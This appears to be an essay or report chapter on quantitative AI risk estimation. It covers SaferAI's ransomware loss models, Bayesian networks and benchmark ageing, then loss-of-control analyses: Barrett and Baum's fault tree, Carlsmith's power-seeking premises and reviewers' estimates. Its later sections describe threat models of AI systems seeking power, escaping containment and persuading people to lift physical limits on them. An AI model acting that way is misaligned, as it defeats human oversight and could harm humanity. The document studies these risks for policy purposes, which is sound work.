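Suppose the baseline harm from a successful attack is most likely $2 million, with a low value of $1 million and a high value of $30 million. Under the distribution SaferAI used for quantities, the mean is (1 + 4 × 2 + 30)/6, or $6.5 million. If the AI estimator raises the most likely value to $3 million but narrows the range to between $1 million and $5 million, the mean falls to $3 million, less than half the baseline mean, even though the most likely harm has increased.

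Evidence from real attacks also counts against the fall in espionage. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's November 2025 report that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a Chinese state-sponsored spying campaign. This is hard to reconcile with the view that AI mostly hinders such attackers, though it does not prove that the group stole more than it would have without AI.

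SaferAI's most detailed figures are for ransomware against small companies. The table gives the AI system's most likely values, with 90% ranges in brackets:

| | Without AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 (4–58) | 18 (5–64) |
| Attacks per group each year | 200 | 215 (71–588) | 250 (72–712) |
| Chance that every technical stage succeeds | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
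| Average harm per success | $0.80 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Product of the four | $102 million | $260 million | $590 million |

The percentages for AI-aided attacks are the products of the most likely values for each stage, and the harm estimate allows for victims who refuse to pay. On these figures, the higher chance of success accounts for about 60% of the increase with the AI of late 2025. It accounts for about 45% with the more capable AI, because more groups take part.

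For the AI of late 2025, 90% of the simulated totals fell between $9 million and $1.7 billion, with the most common near $103 million. The average therefore depends heavily on a minority of very high totals.

The human experts expected much more damage than the AI system did. Its probability estimates were within 6% of theirs on average, but its quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Such differences multiply, so if an estimator puts the number of attackers, the attempts and the harm each 70% too low, the total is 97% too low. For this scenario, the human experts' estimate of the increase in damage was in places more than ten times the AI system's. The other eight scenarios have no human estimate for comparison, so their totals could be wrong by a similar factor.

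### Narrow questions or one broad one

In an online discussion of the models, a critic argued that SaferAI should describe a new AI system to cybersecurity experts and ask how much damage they expect each year. The critic said that multiplying narrow estimates leaves out changes in behaviour that could affect the total more than any of the numbers it includes. More criminals will take up attacks if they become more profitable, and as losses mount, companies will spend more on defence and governments may step in. An expert who answers the broad question can allow for these changes.

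These effects can be large. In the invented example, doubling the chance of success raises the damage from $100 million to $200 million. If the higher profits attract 50% more attackers, the damage rises to $300 million. If companies then improve their defences enough to halve the chance of success, it falls to $150 million. SaferAI's models hold defences constant, which its researchers agreed is probably the models' biggest drawback.

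SaferAI's researchers also defended the narrow questions by pointing out that experts had told them such questions were easier to answer, and that some older studies had found that breaking a quantity into parts improved people's estimates. A single total also doesn't show defenders which stage of an attack to concentrate on. The critic replied that easy agreement on narrow questions could hide disagreement about the total, since experts who disagree about the total must disagree about something that goes into it. The researchers answered that some of that disagreement comes from experts imagining different attacks.

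Asking experts for four numbers and multiplying them can be more or less accurate than asking for the total directly, depending on the kind of error they make. If experts are typically wrong by a factor of two about each number, and the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about four. Multiplying is then more accurate if direct estimates of the total are typically wrong by more than that. But if all four errors point the same way, the product is wrong by a factor of 16. Neither calculation includes the damage from an effect that the formula omits.

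Experts answering a narrow question can still consider some wider factors. When SaferAI's experts discussed how many groups AI would attract, some pointed out that the hardest part of entering the ransomware business is joining an established operation, which AI does not make easier. They also asked whether groups would want the attention that many more attacks would bring. An expert can include these points in an estimate of the number of attackers, but the formula cannot adjust that estimate when profits or defences change.

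GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* surveyed a small group of experts about the total damage from worms, which are self-spreading malware such as NotPetya. Their median estimate of yearly damage was two to five times as high, at tens of billions of dollars, if AI that could help create worms became widely available. In that scenario, their median estimate of the chance that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more of damage in 2026 roughly tripled.

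The second answer is a point on an exceedance curve, which SaferAI's yearly averages do not provide. Murray and colleagues accept that decision-makers may prefer such a probability, and that their own method probably handles extreme losses badly. None of their nine scenarios is a worm, so comparing the two sets of results cannot show which kind of question works better. SaferAI's researchers would like to ask the same experts both kinds of question, but have not had the time or money.

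### Abilities that improve together

Most AI risk models, including SaferAI's, treat their uncertain numbers as largely independent, but AI abilities tend to improve together, as Jackson and colleagues pointed out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*.

The resulting error grows with the number of stages. Suppose an attack has five stages, and a new AI system is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong system gets through each stage 80% of the time and a weak one 20% of the time, so the average for each stage is 50%. Treating the stages as independent gives a 3% chance of completing the attack. The correct figure is 16%, because a strong system completes about a third of its attacks and a weak one almost none.

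SaferAI's models account for some of the dependence between their estimates. The experts estimate each stage assuming that the attacker has got through the previous one and that the AI system has a particular test score. But a score on hacking puzzles leaves out a good deal of what makes a system strong or weak, so the estimates for different stages could still rise and fall together. The models also have no link between, for example, the profit from an attack and the number of people who attempt it. Adding every link would take a lot of work, because experts would have to estimate how strongly each pair of numbers is connected, and ten numbers have 45 pairs.

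Jackson and colleagues propose a different use of Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each box is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows how one affects another. SaferAI's models are technically Bayesian networks too, but each covers one kind of attack and produces a dollar figure. The proposed networks would connect AI abilities, defences and attackers' behaviour across many attacks, and calculate the probability of crossing a threshold society considers intolerable.

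Companies' current thresholds include few probabilities. OpenAI rates a model's cyber abilities as "Critical" if, for example, the model can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. Words such as "many" leave room for argument, and a yes-or-no threshold gives little warning as a model approaches it.

A network could give that warning. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model can carry out a whole attack alone. The chance of more than $10 billion in AI-aided damage next year is 20% if the model can do this and 2% if it can't, so the overall chance is 7.4%. The model then passes a test that 90% of capable models and 30% of other models pass. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that the model is capable rises from 30% to 56%, and the chance of more than $10 billion in damage rises to 12%. The developer could have decided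 beforehand to delay release if the chance of that much damage reached 10%.

The proposal has not yet produced estimates like these from real data. Jackson and colleagues work through an example about fraudulent emails, but leave the choice of a threshold to others. A network also needs many probabilities. A yes-or-no box that depends on five others needs 32, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024.

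Changing the method would not answer the critic's main objection either. The arrows in a standard Bayesian network cannot form a loop, so the network cannot show how attacks change what defenders do, which in turn changes what attackers do. Modellers can get around this by adding a new set of boxes for each month, which multiplies the number of estimates, or by simulating individual attackers and defenders who respond to one another. Both approaches still require the modeller to know how people will respond.

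### How fast the numbers age

When SaferAI ran its simulations in October 2025, the best AI systems could solve about half of the tasks in Cybench, up from 12.5% in 2024. For BountyBench, SaferAI used an older system's score because the leaderboard was out of date, so it probably understated what attackers could do at the time.

Testers have since moved on to harder problems. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to compromise. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI system to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in three of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

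Newer tests are also becoming outdated quickly. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares that model with OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's success rate was 39% on "hard" tasks involving real systems, up from Sol's 17%, and 63% on "easy" ones, up from 14%. Neither model solved any "elite" tasks.

On CyScenarioBench, another of Irregular's test suites, Astra succeeded 59% of the time on average, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the model had reached the "Critical" level. But simulated attacks are easier than real ones. AISI's simulated networks, for example, lack the active defenders and security tools of a well-protected company.

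SaferAI's method accounts for some progress in AI because the experts had already estimated the damage for systems better than those of 2025. A modeller can enter a new test score and read off a new loss. But the estimates stop at a system that solves the hardest tasks in both tests, so SaferAI's models give the same loss for every stronger system.

AI progress can also make excluded scenarios realistic. SaferAI left out attacks by amateurs on power companies and similar targets because it considered them unrealistic. But according to Jackson and colleagues, in early 2025 a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI agent to run a data extortion campaign against 17 organisations in one month. AI systems have improved a great deal since. An amateur would still have to get past the model's safeguards and the target's security staff, but such attacks no longer look safe to ignore.

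In its models, SaferAI assumes that attackers can use the AI freely. In the invented example, if only a quarter of attackers could get past the safeguards, AI would raise the damage from $100 million to $175 million instead of $400 million. That protection may not last long, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's safeguards. In 2025 AISI found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind the best models on cyber tasks. A later comparison found a smaller gap, but it did not cover the advances that began with Mythos Preview.

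Defences are changing as well. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes officials trying out the most advanced models for protecting public services. If defenders adopt AI faster than attackers, an estimate that assumes defences stay the same will be too high, though SaferAI expected attackers to adopt it faster.

A yearly loss estimate therefore needs a date and an assumption about what will change during the year. If AI improved steadily over twelve months from its late-2025 level to the top score on both tests, and the damage rose in proportion, the year's expected loss from ransomware against small companies would be about $425 million. A forecast based only on the AI available in January would give $260 million.

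### Comparing the models with real losses

Murray and colleagues argue that numbers make a risk model easier to correct. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and yearly losses do not change, modelers know something is wrong. There seems to be no published comparison of the nine models with losses in 2026, and SaferAI has said it still needs to check them against real incidents.

It did check the ransomware baseline. The model implies that ten groups, or about 100 people, collect roughly $20 million a year in ransoms. At the same rate per person, the world's estimated 3,000 ransomware attackers would collect $600 million a year. The data firm Chainalysis put actual payments in 2024 at $813 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ransoms make up only about a fifth of the harm in the model, and the check does not test the effect of AI.

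Yearly totals are a poor measure of that effect. According to Chainalysis, ransom payments were 36% lower in 2024 than in 2023. If AI had raised payments by 30% while arrests and refusals to pay halved them, the total would still have fallen by 35%.

The absence of a disaster is also a weak test of SaferAI's models. OECD's *AI Cybersecurity Tools Pose Imminent Global Risk, Prompting Regulatory and Insurance Shifts* (2026) reported in July that no major AI-driven cyber incident had yet occurred. But much of the extra damage in the models comes from ordinary attacks becoming more common or more successful, which can happen without a major incident.

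Counting those ordinary attacks would be a better test, and unlike counting earthquakes, it would not take centuries. The small-company baseline implies 2,000 attacks and 128 successes a year. If the attacks were independent, the number of successes would typically vary by about 11 due to chance. Raising the chance of success to 11% would produce about 220 successes a year, and one year of good records could show that increase.

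Such records do not exist, because victims often keep attacks quiet and criminals advertise only the ones that worked. Insurance claims would cover some of the successful attacks but few of the failed ones. Analysts would also need to know which attackers used AI and to allow for many attacks exploiting the same flaw at once.

Even a successful test on ransomware would not test the estimates of the largest losses. In SaferAI's most severe power-grid scenario, about a million customers lose electricity. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* describes a catastrophic attack as leaving about 100 million people without power for about a week. Such an attack would cause roughly 10,000 times the disruption of the worst cyber attack on a grid so far.

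## Loss of control as an event without precedent

SaferAI could check one part of its ransomware model against the ransoms that victims pay. Nobody can do the same for a permanent loss of human control over AI systems, because it has not happened and might leave nobody to record it. Analysts have instead listed the conditions for such a catastrophe and judged how likely each one is. Their estimates differ by a factor of millions, so it is hard to know how to use them.

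### A fault tree without probabilities

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, applied the reactor engineers' fault tree to superintelligence, meaning AI much more intelligent than humans in every respect. They considered systems that reach this level by repeatedly improving their own software or hardware. In their tree, a catastrophe requires six conditions:

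- Superintelligence is possible by this route.
- People build a first system that can start the process.
- Containment fails, and the system gains a decisive advantage over humanity.
- People try to give the system safe goals and fail, or do not try.
- The system does not develop safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe ones.

If any of these conditions is false, this kind of catastrophe cannot happen. Further branches show how each condition could arise and where precautions might help. For example, boards that review risky research could stop some projects from building the first system. Building that system early might make its self-improvement slower and easier to contain, but would leave less time to work out how to give it safe goals.

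Barrett and Baum could not tell how some of the branches combine. They list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build in beforehand, such as goals that stay the same as the system improves. Any one of the four might be enough, or the system might need them all. If each measure independently has a 30% chance of failing, the overall chance of failure is 0.8% when one is enough and 76% when all four are needed.

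Barrett and Baum seem to have made a mistake at another junction. They write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* if people cannot contain the resulting superintelligence, but their next sentence joins the two conditions with "and". If each safeguard had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that containment fails would be 19% with "or" and 1% with "and".

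They assigned no probabilities because they thought doing so rigorously would take much more research. The tree can help people decide what to work on, but a regulator cannot use it to tell whether the risk exceeds a limit.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did assign probabilities. He was working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and wanted to estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. He considered AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or political strategy. These systems would also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. His argument has six premises, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are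 true:

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
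| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The total is about 5%. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised it to more than 10% but left the figures for the premises unchanged.

He gave the third premise 40% partly because developers might remove most power-seeking by selecting strongly against it in training. On the fourth, he expected smaller accidents to give some warning but doubted that every developer would respond. He was uncertain about the fifth because $1 trillion in damage, only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is very far from the end of human power.

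Carlsmith described his numbers as unstable. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

The forecasters who brought forward their dates for advanced AI in late 2026 would presumably put the first premise well above 65%. Raising it to 95% and changing nothing else gives a total of 7.5%, and raising it to 100% gives only 7.9%. Faster progress could have a larger effect through the third premise, because it leaves less time to solve the technical problem.

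### What other people made of the premises

Open Philanthropy asked a dozen people to review the argument. Their estimates of the total ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. It later paid for a group of superforecasters to do the same, and Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). The table compares his figures with theirs and with those of the lowest and second-highest reviewers:

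| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Lowest reviewer | Second-highest reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Possible | 65% | 80% | 75% | 77% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder | 40% | 58% | 0.1% | 75% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 30% | 90% |
| 5. Permanent loss of power | 40% | 5% | 0.5% | 95% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 98% |
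| Product of the six | 5% | 0.2% | 0.00002% | 44% |
| Total they gave | 5% | 1% | 0.00002% | 65% |

Multiplying the superforecasters' first four figures gives about a 10% chance of a trillion-dollar accident, not far below Carlsmith's 14%. They disagreed with him mainly about whether people would recover from such an accident. A record of smaller accidents would do little to settle this dispute, because both sides already think there is a substantial chance of a very large one.

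The sixth premise is mostly about values. Someone who thinks AI systems might create a good future without us will give the premise a low probability, even if they agree with Carlsmith about everything that would happen. Replacing the superforecasters' 40% with his 95% raises the product of their figures from 0.2% to 0.5%.

### Whether long chains give low answers

In two columns of the table, the total is higher than the product. Part of the superforecasters' gap could come from using medians, because the product of a group's medians need not equal the median of its members' products. But medians can't explain the gap for the second-highest reviewer, a single person whose six figures multiply to 44% but who put the total at 65%.

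Multiplying the probabilities of many premises can give too low an estimate, which critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability, so each extra premise pulls the product further below the right figure. Suppose every premise should get 95%, but a cautious forecaster never goes above 85%. The forecaster gets 72% instead of 90% with two premises, and 20% instead of 60% with ten. Forecasters may also judge later premises without fully assuming that the earlier ones have come true. If AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's precautions, those precautions would probably be weaker than we now think.

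Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, called Carlsmith's 5% estimate much too low in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He used three steps, at 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to a 77% chance of catastrophe. He also thought that survival, rather than catastrophe, required many things to go right. If survival requires a technical solution, its use by every developer and continued enforcement, and each has a 90% chance given the ones before, the chance of survival is 73% and the chance of catastrophe is 27%. Neither the 90% figures nor most of Carlsmith's look alarming, but the two sets give very different chances of catastrophe.

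Carlsmith anticipated much of this. He accepted that his total was a lower bound on the probability of a catastrophe caused by power-seeking AI, since one could happen even if a premise were false, and he would have added a percentage point or two for that. But an argument with few premises can hide necessary steps, and guessing the total directly has its own biases. He also rewrote the argument with three premises, and as a list of ways to avoid disaster, and got about 5% each time. He admitted that this was weak support, because he already had the first answer in mind.

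Recent quantitative work has mostly focused on dangers other than loss of control. Touzet and colleagues found that published scenarios tended to deal with cyber attacks or biological weapons, and Jackson and colleagues say that most analysis of catastrophic AI risk is still qualitative. SaferAI's researchers have said that they treat loss of control much more qualitatively than cyber attacks. This is reasonable, since loss of control has no past cases to use as a baseline.

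### When the analysis itself is wrong

All these estimates assume that the reasoning behind them is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what happens when it might not be. Their test case was the assurance that particle colliders would not destroy the Earth. They split the probability of a catastrophe into two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe | flawed) × P(flawed)

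Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the analysis is seriously flawed, in which case the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw contributes one in a million to the total chance, and the possibility that the analysis is sound adds almost exactly one in a billion. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the analysis's estimate. Refining the analysis until it gave one in a trillion would hardly change the total, because nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

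One in 1,000 probably understates the chance that an analysis is flawed. One statistical study estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues divide the possible errors into those of theory, model and calculation. Even calculations can go wrong, as in 1999, when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. An analysis of superintelligence has no established theory to start from, so its chance of a serious flaw must be far higher than one in 1,000.

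The correction matters most for very low estimates, because they can rise much further than they can fall. The lowest estimate from a reviewer was 0.00002%, or one in five million. If there is a 1% chance that this reviewer's reasoning is badly wrong, and the risk in that case is 5%, the total risk is about 0.05%, which is 2,500 times the reviewer's estimate.

Carlsmith's 5% estimate is much less sensitive to a possible flaw in his argument. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the argument is flawed. If the risk given a flaw is 1%, the overall estimate falls to 3.8%, and if it is 20%, the overall estimate rises to 9.5%. A flaw is unlikely to change his estimate a thousandfold. For estimates close to certainty, a possible flaw lowers the probability.

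The weak point in this method is its estimate of the risk if the analysis is flawed, which is usually a guess. For example, a mistake in a proof that a new kettle will not end civilisation would give us no reason to fear the kettle. The correction is large only when there is a separate reason to take the danger seriously. For AI, the surveys and tournaments provide one, since many informed people put the risk at several per cent.

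A second analysis can reduce the problem if its flaws are independent of the first one's. In the one-in-a-billion example, both analyses would be flawed one time in a million, and the total probability would fall to about two in a billion. But if a tenth of the flaws in each were shared, the total would be about one in ten million. The second analysis would help less for the same reason that a second emergency pump does when one cause can disable both. Two analyses of AI that make the same assumption about how training works may share most of their flaws.

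### What survivors can observe

Humanity's survival so far may not be evidence that extinction is unlikely, because we could not have observed our own extinction, just as an engineer who inspects only standing church towers will never find one that fell. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that people therefore systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes occur.

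*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the effect with a simple model in which a catastrophe has probability P and intelligent life still appears afterwards with probability Q. If P is 50% and Q is 10%, then out of 1,000 planets like ours, the catastrophe strikes 500. Observers appear on 50 of those and on all 500 that escaped. Only 50 of the 550 planets with observers, or 9%, have a catastrophe in their past. Observers who took that share as the probability would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If Q were zero, no observers would find such a catastrophe in their planet's past, however common it was.

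Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, agrees that nobody could discover such an event in their own past, but denies that this biases estimates based on the historical record. In the planet example, 955 planets would have observers if P were 5%, compared with 550 if P were 50%. Our existence is therefore some evidence that P is low, and the shadow argument leaves this evidence out.

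Including it cancels the bias exactly. Out of 1,000 planets, 950 would have observers and a clean record if P were 5%, and 500 would if P were 50%. A clean record therefore favours the lower figure by 1.9 to one, the same ratio we would get by ignoring selection. Similarly, a prisoner who survives a firing squad of fifty marksmen could not have observed being killed, but should still suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.

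Philosophers disagree about whether we may treat our own existence as evidence in this way. If we take our existence as given instead, the anthropic shadow remains. The argument also doesn't remove every selection effect, since we would find ourselves on a habitable planet even if nearly all planets were barren.

The dispute matters little for AI, because even an unbiased record of a few years would be consistent with a high yearly risk. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* proposes an upper limit on the rate of cosmic disasters that avoids the selection effect, but that limit covers only dangers unrelated to human activity. Smaller failures are better evidence, because people survive them and can count them.

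### Acting on weak estimates

A government that waits for a better estimate before restricting a new AI system allows the system in the meantime. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point by comparing AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warning either. When people can't avoid a choice, they have to use whatever rough probabilities are available.

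The usual objection is that a large enough claimed disaster could then justify almost anything, however unlikely the disaster was. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after an imagined stranger who extracts money by promising or threatening something enormous. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disasters are far from tiny. That is true of Carlsmith's estimate but not of the lowest estimate from a reviewer, so the reply will not persuade people who find the lowest estimates most convincing.

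Another approach is to use a probability only if we are confident enough in it for the decision at hand. Zanetti (2023), in *Confidence in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, proposes this for natural hazards, building on work by the philosophers Brian Hill and Richard Bradley. Logic trees require experts to give precise weights to rival models of a rare earthquake, and he doubts that experts who cannot give a precise probability of the earthquake can do this. He would have them give a set of probability ranges instead, with more confidence in the wider ones.

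Suppose an analyst has low confidence that the risk from a planned AI system is between 3% and 7%, and high confidence that it is between 0.1% and 40%. A foundation choosing between two small research grants could use the narrow range. A government deciding whether to allow the system should use the wide range because far more is at stake. But if the government's limit is 1%, the wide range includes values above and below it, so the government cannot determine from the range whether the risk is within its limit.

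The government then needs another rule. If it plans for the top of the range, it will forbid the system, but it will also forbid harmless technologies that nobody has studied much. If it uses a middle value, it is again acting on a single number. Defenders of precise probabilities would say it should have done so from the start, because the average probability is enough to compare the expected losses from two options.

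Regulators can also set requirements that don't depend on a probability. Touzet and colleagues compared five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all five combine probabilistic estimates with deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events. A deterministic rule might require engineers to show that an aircraft can land safely after any one engine fails, however unlikely that failure is. Regulators then use probabilistic estimates for the risks that society will tolerate at some level.

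Nobody can yet give such a guarantee about how a large AI model will behave, because training, not a designer, determines how it works. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research into systems that developers can prove safe. Developers can already guarantee some narrower things, such as a physical limit on how much data leaves a building. But Barrett and Baum point out that a superintelligent system might persuade the people who can remove such a limit to do so.

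A proof would not reduce the risk to zero either. It applies to a mathematical description of the system, and the description or the proof could be wrong. If the chance of such an error is one in 1,000, and an error carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, the remaining risk is one in 10,000. That is far lower than 5%, but someone would still have to estimate it. A guarantee also covers only the events that its writers specify, and the designers of the Fukushima plant had not allowed for the tsunami that struck it.

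Barrett and Baum note that requiring proofs could also delay a launch, and that some researchers would prefer to train a system towards safe goals as it develops. A careful developer that waited for a proof might be overtaken by one that did not, so the requirement would have to apply to every developer able to build such a system.

Until someone can supply the proofs, that requirement would effectively ban the systems it covered. Jackson and colleagues compare rules of this kind to the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, which prohibit the weapons instead of managing the risk. Governments could agree to such a ban without agreeing on a probability. They would still have to decide which AI systems were dangerous enough to include, and people who put the risk at 0.00002% would presumably draw the line differently from those who put it at 77%.
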